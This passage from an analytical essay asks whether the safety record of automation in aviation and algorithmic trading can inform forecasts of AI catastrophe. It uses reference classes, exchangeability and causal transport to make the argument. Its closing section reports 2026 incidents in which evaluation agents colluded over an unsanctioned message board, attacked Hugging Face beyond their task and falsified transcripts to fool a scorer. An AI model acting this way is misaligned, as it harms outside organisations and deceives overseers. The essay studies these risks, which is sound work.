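Carlsmith's definition leaves out two of the features in the table, generality and a learned objective. It doesn't require generality because excellence at a few powerful tasks is enough. But strategic awareness needs a model that covers people and institutions, and a general agent is likely to have one, given what Richens and colleagues proved about agents that handle many tasks. The learned objective comes in later in his argument, because the definition doesn't specify whether the system's aims are bad. Carlsmith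 needs several more premises to get from such systems to catastrophe, including that aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that are attractive to use, and that some of the misaligned ones would seek power on a scale that disempowers humanity.

### Whether a graded combination is a new kind

A defender of the continuum view can reply that the combination is also a matter of degree, because capability, planning and awareness each are. Planning horizons can lengthen gradually, and a system's model of the world can include a little or a lot about its operators. One could therefore line up machines from the thermostat to Carlsmith's systems with no gap, much as Dennett did with beliefs.

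I think the reply is correct, and it does less for the continuum view than it seems to. To see why, give each of the three conditions a degree between 0 and 1 and suppose, purely for illustration, that the danger is their product:

danger = capability × planning × awareness.

The product varies smoothly, as it must according to the reply. But a machine at 0.2 on all three ingredients scores 0.008, and one at 0.8 scores 0.512, so a fourfold increase in each ingredient raises the product 64-fold. People who watched any one ingredient would have seen steady progress and might have expected the danger to grow at the same rate.

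More importantly, the product is zero whenever awareness is zero, however much the system plans. Engineers could therefore have improved refinery planners, which have no awareness of their overseers, for another fifty years without learning how planning affects danger in a system that has some. In the formula, each unit of planning adds danger equal to capability × awareness, so the effect of planning depends on the system's other features. This interaction doesn't require a sharp line between kinds of machine.

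Whether danger multiplies like this is open to dispute. If the dangers of each feature only added up, we could learn a good deal about the combination from experience with each feature separately. The shutdown example supports multiplication, at least for that one behaviour, because the planner prevented the shutdown only when all the conditions held at once. Emergent misalignment and correlated failure support it less clearly, since a general model can do harm in both of those ways without any strategic awareness.

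If the danger does multiply, developers could limit it by keeping any one ingredient near zero. Eric Drexler proposed something close to this in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), where many specialised AI services do the work that others expect of one general agent. Carlsmith gives reasons to doubt that developers will hold back. Planning and awareness are useful for many of the jobs people want done, and they may also result from the most efficient way to build a capable system or from training for something else. Strategic awareness looks especially hard to keep out, because ordinary text often describes governments, companies and the people who run them, and a model trained on none of that text would be of little use for office work.

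## What the safety record of automation can say about AI

Whether the safety record of older machines applies to AI depends partly on what that record contains. Commercial aviation is a good case to examine, because airliners have had automatic controls for decades and official investigators study the crashes.

### Automated flight

The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), counted 51 accidents, eight of them fatal, in 38.7 million flights in 2025. From 2021 to 2025 there was one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights, compared with one for every 3.5 million from 2012 to 2016.

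More automation seems to have made flying safer. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) sorts jets into four generations. The third, from 1980, brought electronic displays and computers that manage the route. The fourth, from 1988, put a computer between the pilot's controls and the aircraft's control surfaces, with limits that, for example, stop a pilot from pulling the nose up so far that the aircraft stalls. Over the ten years to 2025, third-generation jets had 0.14 fatal accidents per million flights and fourth-generation jets had 0.04. According to Airbus' *Accident Rates*, the rate of fatal accidents from loss of control in flight is 91 per cent lower in the fourth generation, with no such accident in the last decade.

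Airbus has an interest in this comparison, since its aircraft made 79 per cent of the fourth-generation flights in 2025. Its figures also leave out the Boeing 787 crash that killed 260 people in June 2025, because investigators had not yet settled the cause, though including it would change the rate only slightly. More importantly, Airbus attributes part of the safety record to regulation, training and safety culture. The record covers computers that pilots supervise and regulators approve, so it is weak evidence about automation without such oversight.

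### Three failures

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing added a program called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down when a sensor showed too steep an angle to the oncoming air. WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures* reports that in October 2018 and again in March 2019, bad data from a single sensor made MCAS force an aircraft into repeated dives until the pilots could no longer pull out. The two crashes killed 346 people. Each aircraft carried a second sensor of the same type, but MCAS didn't compare the two.

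The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blames faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its managers and grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA. Democratic staff wrote the report, but the NTSB, the US government's accident investigator, had already criticised one of the main assumptions. Boeing's hazard assessment in effect treated the pilots as a safety component with predictable performance. It relied on them to recognise and correct an unwanted MCAS command in a particular way, but the crews faced several alarms at once and did not respond as assumed.

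According to US regulators, the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 began when an investment fund used a badly chosen rule for selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price. High-frequency traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

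A simple model shows how such a rule can run away. Let V be the market's ordinary volume per minute, let S be the program's sales, and suppose each contract it sells changes hands m times within the minute. The next minute's sales are then

0.09(V + mS).

If m is 5, sales level off at about 16 per cent of V. If m is above 11, each round of selling causes a larger one, and sales grow until the order is finished. The designers had specified the volume but not the price, which the fund presumably also cared about. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was nearly 1,000 points down on the day, but it recovered most of the loss within half an hour. Economists still argue about how much this order mattered.

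Knight Capital, a large share-trading firm, lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The Securities and Exchange Commission later found that staff had installed new software on only seven of eight servers. The eighth still had an abandoned function that broke a customer's order into small trades and was meant to stop once those trades filled the order. Years earlier, programmers had moved the part that counted the trades, which left the function as a feedback controller with its sensor disconnected, so it kept trading. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent 97 automatic emails about the fault, but nobody acted on them. When engineers stepped in, they removed the new software from the seven good servers, which activated the old function there as well.

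Knight had to disconnect its system, and regulators had to ground the 737 MAX, which they did only after a second crash. In the Flash Crash, an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused futures trading for five seconds. Prices then began to recover, while the fund's program kept selling until it had finished its order. None of the three programs did anything to get round these measures. The record therefore contains bad sensors, bad specifications and bad supervision, but hardly any cases in which a machine's behaviour made its faults harder to find.

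### The reference-class problem

Any single case belongs to many classes, and the classes have different rates. A 50-year-old smoker who runs marathons is in both the class of smokers and the class of marathon runners, which have different death rates. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, the philosopher Hájek (2007) argued that this is a problem for nearly everyone who uses probability, including those who don't define it as a frequency. Someone who treats probabilities as degrees of belief still has to explain why her belief about the runner should follow one rate rather than the other. Hájek thought some theories avoid the problem, but only by leaving unclear why probability should guide anyone's decisions.

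*AI Reference Classes* shows how difficult it is to choose a reference class, since its priors for human extinction range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) builds on Hájek and concludes that switching to degrees of belief doesn't solve this problem. The issue is which objective considerations should constrain those beliefs.

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that someone who makes many predictions at once can use purely statistical tools to reduce the errors caused by a poor choice of reference classes, but that these tools can't settle the probability of an individual case. An insurer with thousands of customers who both smoke and run can find out that its rates for them are wrong. Forecasters of an AI catastrophe can't correct their classes this way, because there might be no more cases after the first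 one they get wrong.

### Exchangeability

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti asked how the forecaster herself judges the cases, rather than which class is the right one. A forecaster regards a series of cases as exchangeable if she gives the same results the same probability in any order. With two flights, for example, she considers "crash, then safe landing" exactly as probable as "safe landing, then crash".

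De Finetti proved that if she would judge an unlimited series in this way, her probability for any particular sequence with k catastrophes in n cases has the form

∫ θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dF(θ).

She must reason as if every case had the same unknown chance θ of catastrophe, with F describing her uncertainty about θ. She can then use past cases to learn about θ, and use what she learns to estimate the chance of catastrophe in the next case.

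Laplace's rule follows if she starts by treating every value of θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n cases without a catastrophe, the probability of one in the next case is

∫ θ(1 − θ)ⁿ dθ / ∫ (1 − θ)ⁿ dθ = 1/(n + 2).

After 10,000 such cases this is about 0.01 per cent, a third of the upper bound that the rule of three would give.

Exchangeability always concerns a particular outcome. An AI agent and an autopilot might be exchangeable for forecasting whether a bored supervisor stops checking the screen, because this depends mostly on the supervisor. They are much less likely to be exchangeable for forecasting whether a system behaves well only in tests. The forecast therefore doesn't require a general answer to whether AI differs "in kind" from an autopilot. A difference matters to the forecast only if it gives a reason to deny exchangeability for the outcome in question.

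De Finetti also allowed for an intermediate case, which he called partial exchangeability. If someone tosses two slightly irregular coins, the tosses of each coin are exchangeable with one another but not with tosses of the other coin. Results from the first coin are still evidence about the second, and the strength of that evidence depends on how alike the coins are. Controllers and AI agents could be like the two coins. But de Finetti's theory doesn't determine how alike they are, because it only gives the consequences of a judgement the forecaster has already made.

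### Facts that license an inference

The philosopher of science John Norton argues that such judgements have to come from facts about the subject. In his best-known example, someone finds that a few samples of bismuth melt at 271 degrees and infers that all bismuth does. Someone else finds that a few samples of wax melt at 91 degrees and infers that all wax does. The two inferences have the same form, but only the first is good, because samples of an element such as bismuth generally share their physical properties, while "wax" is a name for many different mixtures.

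On Norton's view, 10,000 safe thermostats support a forecast about the next one because of known facts about thermostats, such as that each controls only a boiler. Extending the forecast to AI agents requires a relevant fact that is true of both. That both are automatic is too weak, just as the fact that two substances are called wax is too weak to show that they melt at the same temperature. It would be enough that neither can control anything that could do irreversible harm. This is true of an agent that has no tools and whose work someone checks, but a firm that gives its agent access to production servers can't rely on it.

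Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim, who work on the mathematics of cause and effect, give exact conditions for carrying a result from one setting to another. They draw a diagram of what causes what and mark each place where the settings differ. In the simplest case, the settings differ only in how common some background factor z is. The effect of doing x in the new setting is then

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P*(z),

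where the asterisk marks the new setting and the sum runs over the values of z. The old setting supplies the effect at each value of z, and the new setting supplies how often each value occurs.

Suppose, with invented figures, that pilots who monitor an autopilot miss 10 per cent of its faults when their workload is light and 40 per cent when it is heavy. If their workload is heavy a fifth of the time, they miss 16 per cent overall. Now put people in charge of AI agents in an office where the workload is heavy four fifths of the time. If workload affects them as it affects pilots, they will miss

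0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 40 = 34 per cent.

So a result can carry over even though the overall rates differ, and the aviation figure is useful once someone has adjusted it.

The adjustment requires that the factor have the same effect in both settings, and that the old setting include cases of every value of it that occurs in the new one. Let z now be whether a system has learned to recognise tests. The formula then needs the rate at which systems that have learned this cause harm after passing their tests. Reweighting the record of feedback controllers cannot supply that rate, because the record has essentially no such cases. Volkswagen's engine software comes closest, but engineers had programmed it to recognise tests.

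### A forecast with some doubt about exchangeability

A forecaster doesn't have to decide outright whether AI is exchangeable with older automation. Say that she has 10,000 catastrophe-free cases of automation. She gives an 80 per cent chance that AI cases are exchangeable with them, in which case Laplace's rule applies. She gives a 20 per cent chance that they aren't, and in that case she puts the risk at 1 per cent. Her forecast for the next AI case is

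0.8 × 0.01% + 0.2 × 1% = 0.208%,

or about 0.21 per cent. This is some twenty times higher than the automation record alone would suggest.

If she now finds ten times as much automation data, with no catastrophe in any of the 100,000 cases, the first term falls to 0.0008 per cent, but the forecast falls only to about 0.20 per cent. The second term doesn't change, because it describes a possibility in which the automation data is irrelevant to AI. The two terms are equal at about 400 cases, and beyond that most of the forecast comes from her doubt about exchangeability. The extra data doesn't reduce that doubt, since another 90,000 automation cases without a catastrophe are equally probable whether or not AI resembles automation.

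Adding 100 AI cases without a catastrophe to the original 10,000 cases of automation lowers the forecast far more than adding 90,000 more cases of automation. If AI is exchangeable with automation, the chance of 100 AI cases without a catastrophe was 99 per cent. If it isn't, and the risk is 1 per cent per case, the chance was 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. By Bayes' rule, the probability that AI isn't exchangeable drops from 20 to about 8.5 per cent, and the forecast drops to about 0.09 per cent. However, these must be cases in which a catastrophe could have happened, and tests without one are weaker evidence if the system recognises them as tests, as the b(1 − t) calculation showed.

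The result depends heavily on two numbers assumed in the example. The table gives the forecast for other values, all with 10,000 clean cases of automation.

| Chance that AI is not exchangeable | Risk 0.1% if not | Risk 1% if not | Risk 10% if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.011% | 0.020% | 0.11% |
| 20% | 0.028% | 0.21% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 0.055% | 0.51% | 5.0% |

The forecasts differ by a factor of more than 450, and every one of them is consistent with the same record of automation.

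Two kinds of evidence could justify the 20 per cent figure. The first is a historical count of how often an established safety record turned out not to cover a new design. Aviation engineers could attempt this, because certification authorities keep lists of the novel features in each aircraft. The second is evidence about mechanism. If an AI system has limited access, contains little information about its overseers and behaves the same way when researchers disguise their tests, the figure for hidden misbehaviour should be well below 20 per cent. It should be far higher if the system has wide access and changes its behaviour when it identifies a test. The right figure may therefore differ between two products from the same company.

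The 1 per cent is harder to defend because it is the risk from a machine that, by assumption, the old record doesn't describe. It has to come from an argument about how such a machine could cause a catastrophe and how likely each step is. Carlsmith's premises about power-seeking AI are one attempt at such an argument. Multiplying the probabilities of several uncertain steps can make the estimate look more exact than it is, and leaving out a route to catastrophe makes the estimate too low. The range from *AI Reference Classes* can't directly replace the 1 per cent, because it covers all such AI up to 2070 and the example concerns one case.

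Norton might well object to the 0.01 per cent too. Laplace's rule initially assumes that every rate is equally likely, and no fact about thermostats or agents supports that. Most engineers would have given a thermostat a far lower chance of ending civilisation before ever seeing one. This criticism is fair but has little effect on the total, since setting the first term to zero lowers the forecast from 0.208 to 0.2 per cent.

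### What carries over

Much of automation's safety record concerns the people supervising it, and those who supervise AI are much like those who supervised autopilots. Human-factors researchers found in the 1990s that people monitoring an automatic system miss far more of its failures when it has been steadily reliable than when its reliability has varied. This complacency is a reasonable response to a machine that is almost always right, so it is likely to affect someone who has approved an agent's last 500 requests without finding a mistake, and it may get worse as agents improve.

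Mode confusion, in which the operator thinks a machine is in one mode when it is in another, should also carry over to AI. In 1992 an Airbus A320 hit a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. Investigators thought the crew had probably meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in its other descent mode, where the same digits set a much steeper descent of 3,300 feet a minute. Someone who believes that an agent is only drafting a plan, when it has permission to carry the plan out, makes a similar mistake.

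Bad specifications are a problem for AI as well, and a company that rewards an agent for closing customer complaints can expect it to close some without resolving them. Engineers' responses to these problems also apply to AI, including hazard analysis by STPA, independent sensors, gradual installation and automatic limits on losses. Knight Capital would have lost far less if its trading system had stopped at a fixed limit, and the same limit would work on an AI agent that trades shares, whatever caused it to trade too much.

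The safety record of automation includes no cases of strategic behaviour under test. Older machines could pass a test and fail in use because the test was too easy or the conditions had changed, and investigators could find the difference afterwards and add it to the next test. This method fails for a system that chooses its actions partly by predicting how testers will respond, because adding a test may also change what the system does. The 737 MAX passed its certification, and both Boeing and the FAA maintained that it had complied with the rules. Its MCAS software had no information about the certification, so a good enough test of a single failed sensor would have exposed the fault every time.

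### Whether every technology looks unprecedented

A sceptic may say that people always think their new technology breaks with the past, and that they have usually been wrong. This is a good reason to lower the 20 per cent. If only one in twenty such claims had proved right, the forecaster might start at 5 per cent, which would give a forecast of about 0.06 per cent, still six times the figure from Laplace's rule.

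Nuclear weapons show the limits of this reply. In 1942 physicists on the American bomb project worried that a nuclear explosion might set off a runaway reaction in the atmosphere. They calculated, correctly, that the air would lose energy faster than the reaction could supply it, rather than relying on the fact that no earlier explosive had set off such a reaction. In 1954 the designers of the American Castle Bravo test expected a yield of about 6 megatons because they assumed that lithium-7, one form of lithium in the new fuel, would contribute almost nothing. It contributed a great deal, raising the yield to 15 megatons, and fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.

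A general distrust of claims to novelty would have given physicists the right answer in 1942 and the wrong one in 1954. They needed to know how the air would behave in the first case and how the lithium would behave in the second. The first American test of a full-scale hydrogen bomb, in 1952, was little help in predicting the lithium's behavior because that device used liquid deuterium as fuel. Anyone would have put the 1952 and 1954 bombs in the same class, but the first was a poor guide to whether the second would have an unexpectedly large yield.

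### Speculative risk

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor object to assigning such probabilities at all. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that it is uncertain whether the true risk is zero and that more observation or research might settle this. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either going to hit or not, and further measurements showed which. A 10 per cent forecast of nuclear war in the next decade is different because it mostly reflects uncertainty about how events might unfold, which more observation is unlikely to remove.

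The distinction is useful, and it applies to the example above. The 20 per cent mainly reflects a lack of knowledge about how AI systems work, which research could reduce. But a risk isn't small just because it may turn out to be zero. Until the measurements came in, a 2 per cent chance that YR4 would hit was as good a reason to prepare as any other 2 per cent chance of the same damage, and astronomers responded by pointing more telescopes at it.

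Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that astronomers had good grounds for their 2 per cent estimate, because they knew the laws of motion and the errors of their telescopes, and could check such figures against many other asteroids. Nobody can check a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI in this way, so a policy based on that number may have very little basis. This is their strongest point, and the table of forecasts supports it, but it applies equally to a forecast of zero and to a forecast of 0.01 per cent drawn from the history of automation.

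They make practical recommendations without relying on a numerical estimate of the risk. They want policymakers to prioritise reducing uncertainty and building resilience, for instance by hardening critical infrastructure, which would help against both misuse and misalignment. They oppose nonproliferation, meaning attempts to keep powerful AI in few hands, because it would concentrate power and could make other risks worse. The first two recommendations are sensible under almost any forecast. The third depends on how large the speculative risk is, since, as they acknowledge, defences against an uncontrollable system can conflict with defences against concentrated power.

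The asteroid comparison also leaves out the possible effect of observation. Measuring an asteroid doesn't change its path, so each observation brings astronomers closer to the answer. If an AI system behaves differently when it is being tested, more ordinary observations may not resolve the uncertainty. Research could still resolve it, but not with tests that the system recognises.

### The incidents of 2026

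AI systems are starting to build their own safety record, which bears more directly on the 20 per cent than the record of autopilots does. The most serious case is the attack in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was running an evaluation in which agents had to break into specified target programs. Many of the agents found a way to communicate with one another and then attacked Hugging Face, although this was not part of their task.

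The fullest outside account comes from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of the investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third for Redwood Research, a safety laboratory. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, sent more than 70,000 messages and files through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined the attack. Its main purpose seems to have been to learn how the evaluation's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers.

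Some of the behaviour the investigators describe has no counterpart among autopilots or trading programs. Agents divided up the work, and one handed out hundreds of assignments. Some risked failing their own task by running experiments to get information for the group. They joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks. They believed the scorer would read the records of their actions, so they looked for ways to alter those records, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained small falsifications. This is strategic behaviour under test in a fairly literal sense, and it supports the view that the safety record of earlier automation doesn't cover such systems.

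The same account supports a more ordinary explanation. Unintended flaws in the evaluation left many of the agents with impossible tasks, and these agents were usually the ones that began looking for ways to cheat. The agents could communicate because they shared a software service that its makers hadn't designed to keep users apart. The evaluation called for hacking, so OpenAI had directed the agents towards the skills they misused. An engineer trained by Leveson would recognise a faulty specification, a missing barrier and slow supervision. The agents were also trying to defeat a check that, as far as the investigators could tell, the scorer didn't make.

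Anthropic's disclosure the same month also fits both readings. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reports that the company's models had broken into three real organisations during evaluations going back to April. Anthropic had misconfigured the evaluations, so on one reading the breaches are like a test missile fired with the wrong coordinates. On the other reading, that comparison fails because a missile doesn't look for a new way in when the first one fails.

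The two readings are compatible, because they explain different things. Bad configuration explains how the agents at OpenAI could reach one another and the outside world, but not why they used that access as they did. An autopilot connected to the same software service would have done nothing with it. Still, the number of agents that misbehaved is poor evidence of how common the tendency is. The 700 attackers were not independent cases, since they read the same messages and many followed the same plans. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and most never used the board.

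How much the incident should change a forecast depends on how much more likely it was if AI isn't exchangeable with older automation than if it is. If it was twice as likely, the forecaster's 20 per cent becomes 33 per cent, and her forecast rises to about 0.34 per cent. If it was ten times as likely, the 20 per cent becomes 71 per cent, and the forecast rises to about 0.72 per cent. Someone who attributes the incident entirely to configuration would keep the 20 per cent unchanged. Because the incident was not a catastrophe, it is much weaker evidence about the 1 per cent.

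Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. To analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts, they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their investigation did not cover OpenAI's earlier incidents in training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigations of such incidents to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether a developer's planned fixes address the cause. The answers would help decide between the two readings. A developer could also repair the isolation, remove the impossible tasks and run the evaluation again. If the agents then kept to their tasks, that would be good evidence for the ordinary explanation. If they still looked for ways to deceive the scorer when they had solvable tasks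 and no obvious opening, it would be hard to argue that configuration was the main cause.
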